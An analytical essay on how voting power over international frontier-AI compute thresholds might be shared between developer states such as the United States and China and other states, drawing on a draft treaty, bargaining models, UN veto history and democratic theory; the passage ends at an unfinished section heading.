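# How much voting power other states can hold over frontier AI thresholds before the leading AI states leave

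## What states would decide together, and which of them could walk away

In a threshold regime, several states jointly set the levels of capability, computing power or risk at which AI development must slow down or stop. States have agreed on common limits for other hazards, such as nuclear warheads and ozone-depleting chemicals. As of late November 2026, no global regime sets binding limits on AI, and governments have barely begun to discuss what one might contain.

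A frontier AI state, or developer state, is one in whose jurisdiction companies build the most capable models, at present chiefly the United States and China. Every other state is a non-developing state, including rich ones such as Norway and poor ones such as Niger. A badly set limit on frontier AI would affect non-developing states too, and many of them want a share in setting it. Developer states can refuse to join an agreement on limits, or leave it later, and a limit that none of them observes restrains very little. The question is how much voting power non-developing states can hold before the developer states leave.

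### What a limit on AI involves

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty that includes specific numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and fear that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) would lead to human extinction if companies built it with anything like today's methods. Their draft is therefore severe, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is detailed enough to show what states would be voting on.

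The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals. The total number used in training is a rough measure of how much computation went into a model. The draft prohibits any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, and below 10^22 a developer needs no approval. Some existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using such models, but nobody could lawfully repeat a training run of that size.

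The members would first have to choose a limit on training, though nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues describe their own figures as guesses, and they deliberately set them low because they think a ceiling that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. A government that fears extinction less and values economic growth more would pick a different number from the same evidence.

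Members would then need to establish whether a particular training run has crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot observe the operations inside a data centre, so the draft regulates the chips. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. This limit is consistent with the draft's other numbers. At half the H100's peak speed, which is on the order of 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would still have to judge whether a cluster is running an old model or training a new one. Governments will dispute some of those findings, so the draft includes a procedure for settling disputes.

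The agreement also needs consequences for crossing a threshold. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and they would let states escalate to other ways of disrupting a project that aims at superintelligence. States outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them.

Finally, members would have to keep lowering the compute ceiling. The draft cites a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a ceiling fixed at 10^24 FLOP would allow more capable models every year, and after a little over four years a developer could get from 10^22 FLOP what took 10^24 at the start. The draft also restricts research to slow this trend, but it is uncertain how well that would work, so it matters what default applies when members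 cannot agree on a new decision. If the old ceiling stays in force, a member that blocks every revision in effect gets a looser limit each year without needing a vote to raise it.

Relaxing the limit would be just as contentious. Scher and colleagues expect a long halt, possibly lasting decades. They suggest lifting it after researchers have spent years building a record of solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and have reached a consensus on the methods. Somebody would have to judge when that has happened, and the draft's governing body is an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China.

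### Voice, votes and ways out

Suppose the members of such a regime consider cutting the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. A state can relate to that decision in several ways.

Voice is the right to be heard, consulted or represented, without power to decide. States have voice in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations opened in Geneva in July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the UN described it as giving every government an equal seat, but the Dialogue is a discussion and nobody has to obey its conclusions. A binding vote counts towards a decision that all members must obey, even those who voted against it. If China votes against the cut and loses, Chinese companies must still stop at 10^23.

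A veto lets one member stop a decision alone, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can stop a resolution. An opt-out is milder and lets a member exempt itself from a decision while staying in the regime. For example, if the United States filed an objection to a cut in the training threshold, its companies could keep training up to 10^24 FLOP while the cut bound every other member.

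Non-participation means refusing to join an agreement, and exit means formally withdrawing from one. Scher and colleagues point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever signing the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and that North Korea did so as a former signatory.

Some voting rules fall between a simple majority and a veto. A blocking minority is the smallest group of members that can stop a decision together. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, for instance based on contribution or use, so a state with many AI chips might hold twenty votes and a state with none might hold one. A double majority requires a decision to win a majority in each of two groups counted separately, such as the developer states and all other states.

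The economist Albert O. Hirschman introduced the pairing of exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a club or a state can leave it (exit), or stay and try to change it by voting or other means (voice). Hirschman was most interested in how the two affect each other. A member who could plausibly leave tends to get a better hearing. But where leaving is easy, the members who would have pressed hardest for change may leave first, and the organisation loses the people who might have repaired it. Loyalty delays exit and gives voice time to work.

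In a threshold regime, a state that doesn't develop frontier AI could speak and perhaps vote, but its departure would barely disturb a limit on frontier training unless it supplied essential chipmaking equipment. A developer state's departure could wreck the limit, and every other member would know this while voting. Economists who study treaties would describe this with a participation condition, under which a state stays only if it expects to do at least as well inside the regime as outside. A state could lose an occasional vote and still want to stay, but one sufficiently damaging loss might lead it to leave.

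### Who builds frontier AI, and what they would give up

The United States accounts for about 75 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China for about 15 percent, according to figures from the UN's new scientific panel on AI cited in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). That leaves about 10 percent for all other countries combined. Computing power is an imperfect proxy for who builds the best models, since a company can rent chips in another country, but it is what a FLOP ceiling would restrict.

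The United States is ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without global enforcement, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Such estimates date quickly, but the order of the three still affects their incentives. A common ceiling would remove the leader's advantage, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their own proposal, but it would at least stop the leader from pulling further ahead of the state in second place.

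China would not necessarily be the more willing member. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has its own reason to refuse a freeze. The US and China must also watch each other, because if one left the regime, the other would have a strong reason to follow.

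The United States and China also differ in how much support they could expect in a vote. In an assembly where each state has one vote, China would start with many supporters and the United States, as things stand, with few. The UN's record for 2026 gives some idea of the numbers.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel will publish an annual report synthesising existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, but it has no power to restrict anything. Even so, the United States asked for a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.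 American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Geneva dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She told the organisation to keep to its core missions rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that she also complained the experts had not been selected transparently. She said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence.

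The United States voted against a body for summarising research, so it is far from accepting one that could stop an American training run. It gave two kinds of reasons. A veto would partly address its fear of authoritarian influence, because no coalition could then impose a rule on it. But a veto would not address its objection to regulation itself, which applies to any ceiling, whoever votes on it.

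American officials repeated both objections through the year. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged governments to focus on AI's opportunities rather than on restricting it, and IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) described his speech as a rejection of any global framework. He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of the meeting. At home, under an executive order of 2 June, the government asks developers for up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. Brookings notes that the scheme is voluntary and that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. An international ceiling would therefore place a requirement on American companies that their own government has declined to impose.

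Still, the United States took part in the UN's Geneva dialogue at working level. The dialogue may not last, since the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more meeting.

The consultations before Geneva also make it less clear what states that are not developing frontier AI want. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first, while most other groups put safety first, IT-Online reported. In the February debate, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It asked for international frameworks that guarantee the "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Uruguay did not specify whether "inclusion" meant a voice or binding votes, so its statement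 is not evidence of a worked-out demand for votes on capability limits.

China has presented itself as the champion of that bloc. It supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing wants the UN to play the central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But two months earlier China had set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding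 nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Cameroon, and places WAICO outside the UN system.

The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, still attended the signing. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told the conference the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The aims Xinhua lists are cooperation, governance and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. They do not include limiting anyone's capabilities. China has not offered in any of these statements to let a majority of other states rule on its models. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica three weeks before signing up to WAICO, so at least one state that isn't developing frontier AI sees no need to choose between them.

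When the two developer states negotiate about AI risk, they negotiate with each other. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. They added a channel for communicating about AI incidents at their Washington summit in September, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that the next round of talks would be in November. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

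The incident channel will need its own threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. This threshold would be more modest than a ceiling on training, but it is the closest the two governments have come to setting any AI threshold together, and no other state is involved.

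In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the US-China AI dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese account. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

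Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders before that meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. It also reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had, a day earlier, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between Washington and Beijing allow. Nothing in November clearly proves him wrong, since the two governments are discussing incidents, testing and human control, but neither has publicly proposed a common limit on capability.

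### Four positions on dividing the power

People who want a threshold regime anyway disagree about who should control it.

- Developer states should each hold a veto, because a limit depends on their compliance and they will not join on weaker terms.
- States that build no frontier AI should hold binding votes, because their populations bear the risks of systems that other countries build.
- Willing states should conclude a treaty without the developer states, accepting a possessor boycott (the refusal of states that hold a technology to negotiate or join a treaty restricting it) in the hope that the treaty will put pressure on them later.
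- Developer and non-developing states should share the power to block, through weighted votes, double majorities or similar rules, so that neither group can set or change a limit over the united opposition of the other.

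## The case for giving developer states a veto

Supporters of a veto for developer states argue that a ceiling on training restrains AI only if the states whose companies could exceed it enforce it at home, and that no outside body could easily compel Washington or Beijing to do so. Before joining, each of these states will ask what happens if the other members adopt a rule it considers ruinous. Under majority voting it would have to obey or leave, whereas a veto would let it block the rule, so it could join without fearing that others would change the terms later. Supporters also argue that a veto would weaken the regime little, because a developer state would probably have ignored any rule it cared enough to block, and the rules that did pass would have the consent of every state able to break them.

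### When a developer state would stay

Some simple algebra shows what this argument depends on. Suppose a developer state gains b from belonging to the regime, for example because the ceiling also binds its rival. With probability q it loses an important vote, and losing costs it L. If it leaves, it gives up b and also pays c, which might include sanctions or lost access to chips. Staying is then worth b − qL on average, and leaving is worth −c. The state stays as long as b − qL is at least −c, which rearranges to:

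qL ≤ b + c

This is the participation condition. If b = 4, c = 2 and L = 20, the right-hand side is 6, so q can be at most 0.30. A state that expected to lose more often than that would leave. The model and the numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real values for the United States or China.

A regime's designers can change four things. Voting rules change q, the chance that a developer state loses a vote. Opt-outs, narrow mandates or compensation can reduce L, the damage from losing. Access to shared safety research, or better assurance about what a rival is doing, would raise b. Penalties for leaving raise c.

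A veto sets q to zero, so the size of L no longer matters. This is much of its appeal, because governments cannot know in advance how harmful a future rule will be. If L were 100 instead of 20, the highest tolerable q would fall from 0.30 to 0.06. A government that cannot rule out an enormous loss may insist on a q of zero.

It is harder to get a state to join than to keep it in. A state that never signed faces no exit penalty, so unless the members penalise outsiders, it joins only if qL is at most b. With the same numbers, q can be at most 0.20. A developer state that put its chance of losing at 0.25 would stay if it were already a member but would refuse to sign. Heavy exit penalties could even deter states from joining, since they would hold them to rules they might come to dislike.

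If a government thinks a common ceiling would do it more harm than good (b is negative), no voting rule gives it a reason to join, even one that includes a veto over later changes. The Trump administration objects to international regulation of AI in any form, which suggests that it currently holds this view.

The algebra doesn't cover a state's decision to stay or leave after it loses a vote. A government deciding whether to join can average over good and bad outcomes, but one that has just lost a vote faces the full loss, L. In the example, that loss is 20, while the state would give up only 6 by leaving. It would leave unless it expected enough benefit from the regime in later years.

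### What happens after a lost vote

The economists Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, modelled governments in this position. The *American Economic Review* published their article in 2006. In their model, governments vote again and again on joint actions, and no outside authority can enforce the result. An action works only if every member takes part, which is a fair description of a training ceiling that one developer state could undo. A government in the minority goes along only if the gain from defecting now is no larger than the future cooperation it would lose:

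gain from defecting ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

Here U is the average benefit a member gets from each decision, and δ is the weight its government gives to the future, on a scale from 0 to 1. This weight is higher when governments are stable and when the organisation makes decisions often.

To see how demanding this is, suppose three states are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of one another. Each joint action gives its supporters 1 and takes 1 from its opponents. Under majority rule, each state gains an average of 1/4 per decision. A state on the losing side avoids a loss of 1 by defecting, so it complies only if δ is at least 0.8. If it would lose 10 on one rare issue, δ would have to be about 0.98.

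Maggi and Morelli find that when δ is too low, the best rule is unanimity, which gives every member a veto. Raising the required majority from, say, 60 to 80 percent would make states lose less often, but a state that did lose would be just as tempted to defect. Any reduction in q does make the participation condition easier to meet, so a supermajority might persuade a developer state to join but fail to keep it from leaving after one serious defeat.

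The same model gives less support to a veto over everything. If some issues matter much more than others, then for a middle range of δ it is best to require unanimity on the high-stakes issues and a majority on the rest. Payments to the losing side also widen the range in which majority voting can survive. For AI, this would suggest a veto over the training ceiling and perhaps a majority vote on how companies report the size of a training run.

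The model assumes that all governments are alike and choose the voting rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. Either every government gets a veto or none does, which is more awkward for anyone who wants vetoes for developer states alone. In reality, the United States and Niger already have a fair idea of where each will stand on frontier training. Maggi and Morelli suggest in their closing remarks that if some members would lose less from a break-up, the best rule might give a veto only to those members, but they describe this as initial intuition and leave the analysis for later.

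### Power outside the voting rules

Giving two states a veto each would not make them equally powerful. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) analysed bargaining among veto holders when one of them, a superpower, can also act alone or with an ally. This option helps the superpower secure agreements that others would otherwise veto, though usually not on its preferred terms. Uncertainty about whether it would act alone can sometimes lead to it doing so. In an AI regime, the developer state that expected to do better in an unrestricted race could obtain more concessions in return for signing, even though its rival held the same veto.

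Powerful states can also get their way without a formal veto. Stone, in *Controlling Institutions*, a 2011 book on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the European Union, argues that states with attractive outside options "cannot commit to abide by disadvantageous rules when their preferences are intense". International organisations keep such states by accommodating them through informal procedures. Stone uses this to explain how the United States could control the IMF with only 17 percent of the votes. Formal rules apply in ordinary times, and the leading state takes over when the stakes are high. *Controlling Institutions* adds that formal rules generally serve to protect the weak, so they still matter to weaker members.

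An AI regime could in principle work like this, with formal majority voting and an informal understanding that other states won't outvote Washington or Beijing on crucial questions. Other states would accept this more readily than an explicit privilege. But it could weaken the regime's legitimacy, as Stone thinks the IMF's tilt towards American preferences did in much of the developing world. The IMF also had only one dominant member, whereas two rivals that distrust each other would probably want their protection in writing.

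### Rule changes that every major state must sign

One proposal would build the veto into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that manufacturers would add to each chip. The processor could verify what the chip had done and enforce rules on what it may do next. The technology is still a proposal, and states would need to trust that no rival had put a backdoor in it.

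The rules would sit in the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. Changing them would require every member of a group of "approvers" to sign the new version cryptographically. Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be major states or groups of states. Manufacturers would load the approvers' keys into each device during assembly. If China withheld its signature, no properly functioning chip anywhere would accept the change.

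Each set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep running an old version. But if the approvers failed to agree on a replacement, every AI chip would lock, and one state could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. A single state could still block a change to the rules but could not lock the chips by refusing to sign.

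Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist the obvious alternative to a veto, which is letting a supermajority change the rules. A coalition could write rules that slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country, either because of a political quarrel or to force a leading developer to share its technology. They see no clear mechanism that would guarantee neutral rules, so they expect each major state to bargain for enough votes to block changes alone. They acknowledge that some people would welcome a supermajority's power over a single state as a check on concentrated power. States might accept that power if they were unsure which of them it would be used against, but the United States and China have good reason to think it would be one of them.

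The paper sets the number of votes a state needs to block a rule alone one vote too low. It gives the threshold as n − k or more, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to pass a rule, but the state needs more than n − k. If 7 votes out of 10 pass a rule, a state with 3 votes cannot stop the other 7, so it needs 4.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the main drawback of requiring every signature. A restriction passes only if all the approvers think the risk justifies it, so the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the limit. Adding approvers slows decisions and makes this problem worse, because a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant one. Smaller states that are left out may see little reason to cooperate, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could sign jointly as one approver.

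Whether a veto favors the most risk-tolerant state depends on what happens when states can't agree. If a majority can keep extending the old rules, a state that likes those rules can keep them by refusing every change. But if an extension also needs every signature, any approver could let the rules lapse and the chips lock, so AI development would continue only while the most cautious approver consented. Aarne and Petrie think this is defensible because the risks fall on everyone. It would be more practical if chips for running existing systems could fall back on a basic set of permissions while research chips stopped. But they expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Developer states would more readily accept a veto that leaves the old rules running because it can't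 be used to stop their AI development, but this also means it protects other states less.

### An executive council of two

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the veto to members of a political body, the Executive Council, which would begin with the United States and China. Any new action would require consensus, so either state could block it. Each could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would track chips and oversee training. The Council could admit more members, probably states with significant power or some specific leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues would still keep it small, because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve each change.

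The Council may invite some of the other parties to join its debates. All of them may attend a review conference every three years and propose amendments, which the Council can decline to adopt. An amendment takes effect for all parties once the Council agrees. The two founders also have privileges in daily operations. For example, a company in Brazil would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site to conduct a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

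The technical body's director-general may change a training threshold immediately, without the Council, only if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either member can block approval. This keeps L small, because a developer state that disliked an emergency limit would lose a month of training rather than several years.

Scher and colleagues regard consensus as a safeguard against governments relaxing the limits under short-term pressure. This works because their ceiling starts low. Consensus would protect a high ceiling equally well if the two states began with one. It also makes the limits harder to tighten, which matters even in their draft because improving algorithms would keep increasing what a developer can do with 10^24 FLOP.

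The Council must also reach consensus before inspectors can make a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site on about a day's notice. China could therefore block an inspection in China. The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, with unfiltered access to everything the technical body learns. As a last resort, any party may also take "protective actions" against a dangerous project, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, which the Council reviews only afterwards. Because a rival could still act alone after a veto, enforcement between the two founders would rest heavily on intelligence and the threat of force.

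The terms for leaving are severe. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it would remain open to protective actions after it left. On paper, these terms make c very large. A developer state might agree to them because its veto protects it from new rules it could not accept, but every other party would be agreeing to them without that protection.

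### The bargain of 1945

The UN Security Council is the best-known case of powerful states demanding a veto as a condition of joining. The US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and the governments that planned the UN did not want to lose a great power again. At Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed that permanent members should be able to block important decisions. The Soviet Union insisted that a permanent member should be able to vote even on disputes in which it was involved, but the four governments could not agree on this.

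Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that a permanent member of the UN Security Council would have to abstain from votes on recommending a peaceful settlement to a dispute it was party to. It would keep its veto over sanctions or force, including any used against itself.

Fifty states met in San Francisco that spring to finish the Charter, and many of the smaller ones objected to the veto. Australia tried to remove it from peaceful settlement, but the committee rejected its amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. In a statement of 7 June, the four sponsoring powers said that permanent members could not be expected to accept a duty to act under a decision they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, tore up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates and told them they would be doing the same if they defeated the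 veto.

The smaller states got some concessions in return. Under Article 27 of the original Charter, a decision needed seven of the Council's eleven votes, so the five permanent members could not act without at least two elected members. The permanent members also confirmed that none of them could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. In the General Assembly, every state had one vote and could raise any matter within the scope of the Charter, although the Assembly could only make recommendations on peace and security. Article 109 provided for a possible conference to review the Charter after ten years, but none has ever met. Any amendment needs ratification by all five permanent members, so each can block the removal of its veto.

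Smaller states accepted the Security Council veto because a United Nations without the great powers would have done little to protect them. States that do not develop frontier AI might accept a developer veto over AI ceilings for the same reason. But a veto over new rules would give a developer state less freedom than the Security Council veto gives its holders. A deadlocked Security Council leaves a permanent member as free as it was before, while a deadlocked threshold regime may leave a developer state bound by an existing ceiling.

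Choosing the veto holders would also be harder. The Charter names five states, and the same five seats carry the veto more than eighty years later. Leadership in AI could change much faster. A treaty that named the United States and China might soon leave out a state whose compliance it needed. Giving a veto to any state with a frontier model would avoid this but reward governments for building one.

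### Paralysis and self-judging

Critics object that a veto lets its holders paralyse the regime and act as judges in their own case. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council voted on a resolution deploring the invasion. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it, which the abstention rule agreed at Yalta did not prevent.

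A developer state could use its veto over AI in a similar way. Suppose one of its companies trains a model that shows a dangerous new capability, and other members want to lower the ceiling. The developer state, which would have the most to lose commercially, could block the change. It could also block an inspection if other members suspected that the company had already broken the existing limit. People in countries without frontier AI would bear part of the risk and have no way to override the decision.

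Veto holders reply that a vote cannot make a nuclear power stop. An order to use force against one would be ignored or would start a war, and a veto prevents that order. Other states can still respond after a veto. Five days after the Russian veto, the General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, and many governments imposed sanctions without waiting for the Council.

This reply is convincing about force and sanctions against a veto holder, where L is enormous. It is much weaker for decisions that impose a smaller loss. In the earlier example, b + c was 6, so a state would accept a loss of 5 even if it were certain to lose the vote. An inspection that protected commercial secrets, a reporting rule or a short emergency limit might impose a loss that small. The argument from compliance therefore supports a veto only over decisions that could drive a developer state out.

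The veto also does not make its holders respect the institution. Stone notes that the United States marginalised the Security Council when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The veto let the United States block decisions it opposed, but did not require it to wait for the Council's approval before acting.

Vetoes also affect b, which the simple model treats as fixed. Part of what the United States would gain from a threshold regime is the assurance that China's limits will keep up with the technology. A Chinese veto weakens that assurance, and an American veto would weaken China's assurance about the United States. If two vetoes together cut b from 4 to 1, both states would still satisfy the condition and stay, but the regime would do much less to restrain either of them.

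## The case for binding votes for states that build no frontier AI

If the United States and China each held a veto over the training ceiling, Kenya or Australia could argue against raising it but could not stop the two from agreeing to raise it. Supporters of binding votes consider this unjust, because a disaster caused by an American or Chinese model could kill people anywhere. They also consider it imprudent, because the two governments with the most to gain from a higher ceiling would decide how much risk everyone else bears.

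Few governments have put the case this bluntly. In the General Assembly's February debate, Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to the United Nations. Spain's representative said that AI demands "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the experts on the UN secretary-general's High-level Advisory Body on AI, comes closer to making the case for votes. It argues that equity requires more voices to have "meaningful roles in decisions about how to govern technology that affects us". A UN press release quoted by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, warned that AI's impacts "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". A "say" could mean a hearing rather than a vote, so most of the argument for votes has to come from political theory.

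### Who has been missing

Supporters often cite the finding that, of the UN's 193 members, 7 had joined all seven of the major existing AI initiatives and 118 had joined none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, repeats these figures.

The numbers originally come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which counted a state as a party to an initiative if it had endorsed the text, but not if it only belonged to the European Union or the African Union. The seven initiatives were the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The count excluded regional agreements and UN texts, including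 UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The states that had joined none of the seven included 48 of 54 in Africa, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the UN's Western European and Others Group had joined at least one.

The finding that seven states joined all seven initiatives while 118 joined none is weaker evidence for binding votes than it first appears. Only a G7 member could have joined all seven, because one was a G7 statement. Six of the seven states that did (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) build no frontier AI, while China, which does, is not among them. None of the initiatives sets a capability limit, so the 118 missed discussions and declarations rather than votes on a threshold. They have since gained a seat in the UN's Geneva dialogue.

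Kerry (2024), in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, criticised the count when it appeared in a leaked draft. He thinks it made sense for the G7 to go first, since AI had advanced most in those countries and small groups of like-minded states can move faster than 193 with very different interests. He also points out that Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria had each taken part in at least one existing effort. This is a good defence of how voluntary principles came about, but a weaker one for a rule that binds states that had no part in writing it.

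### Who bears the risk

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Philosophers call this the all-affected principle. A farmer in Niger who never uses a frontier model could still die in a pandemic that someone designed with one, so the principle would give that farmer a say in how capable such models may become.

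Setting a threshold involves both estimating a risk and deciding how much of it to accept. Developer states have better evidence for the estimate. Kerry notes that most of the data about AI is unavailable or unknown outside a relatively small group of experts. But knowing that a training run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe gives a government no special insight into whether people in Niger should accept those odds. The all-affected principle applies to this second judgement, and states can follow it while leaving the estimate to specialists.

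One objection to the principle comes from Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice affects them all deeply, but that does not entitle them to vote on whom she marries. A developer state could argue that other states likewise have no claim to vote on what its companies do on its own territory. The comparison fails because the rejected men had no right to marry her, whereas people in Niger have a right not to be killed. Still, a right against harm does not always require a vote, since courts can order a factory to compensate its neighbours without letting them run it. But compensation is no use after a global catastrophe, so the protection has to come beforehand, and somebody has to decide how much is enough.

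Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) raises a different difficulty. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who gets to vote. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. That would be much less absurd for a limit meant to prevent a global catastrophe than for a city's parking rules, because the worst outcome would affect everyone.

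The principle doesn't imply that votes should be equal, however. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes in a decision. If everyone might die, the stakes are about equal for each person. But a ceiling would also mean losses of money and military advantage, mainly for the United States and China. The reasoning that gives Niger a vote therefore also gives the developer states a claim to more than one vote each.

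### Judges in their own cause

Supporters of binding votes cite the legal maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own case. They apply it to developer states, which would gain much of the revenue and strategic advantage from a higher threshold while other countries bore most of the danger.

Suppose raising the ceiling would bring a total benefit of G and carry a probability p of a catastrophe that does harm H. A developer state receives a share g of the benefit and suffers a share s of the harm. If it counts only its own people, it favours the higher ceiling when gG is greater than psH, or:

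p < (g/s) × (G/H)

A government that counted everyone equally would accept the risk only when p is less than G/H, so the developer state tolerates g/s times as much risk as an impartial government would. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. If harm were spread evenly across people and the US received 40 percent of the benefit, it would accept ten times the impartial level of risk. China has about 17 percent of the population, so with the same share of the benefit it would accept a little over twice the impartial level.

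Nobody knows the real shares, and the model leaves out the rivalry between the United States and China, which gives each a further reason to accept risk. It also leaves out the many millions of Americans and Chinese that a catastrophe on this scale would kill, which is a reason for caution. A government that believed the danger was real would take it seriously without foreign votes. The bias matters most when the harm is large but survivable and falls mostly abroad.

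The formula also applies to states that don't develop frontier AI. A state that expected no benefit from it would have a g of zero and should refuse any risk, even if the models would cure diseases elsewhere. Other governments may be more willing to accept risk, since they ranked capacity-building above safety before the Geneva dialogue. Non-developing states therefore have a stake in the decision too. The self-judging argument is a good reason not to let developer states decide alone, but it is not a reason to let the other states decide instead.

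### The Medicare breach

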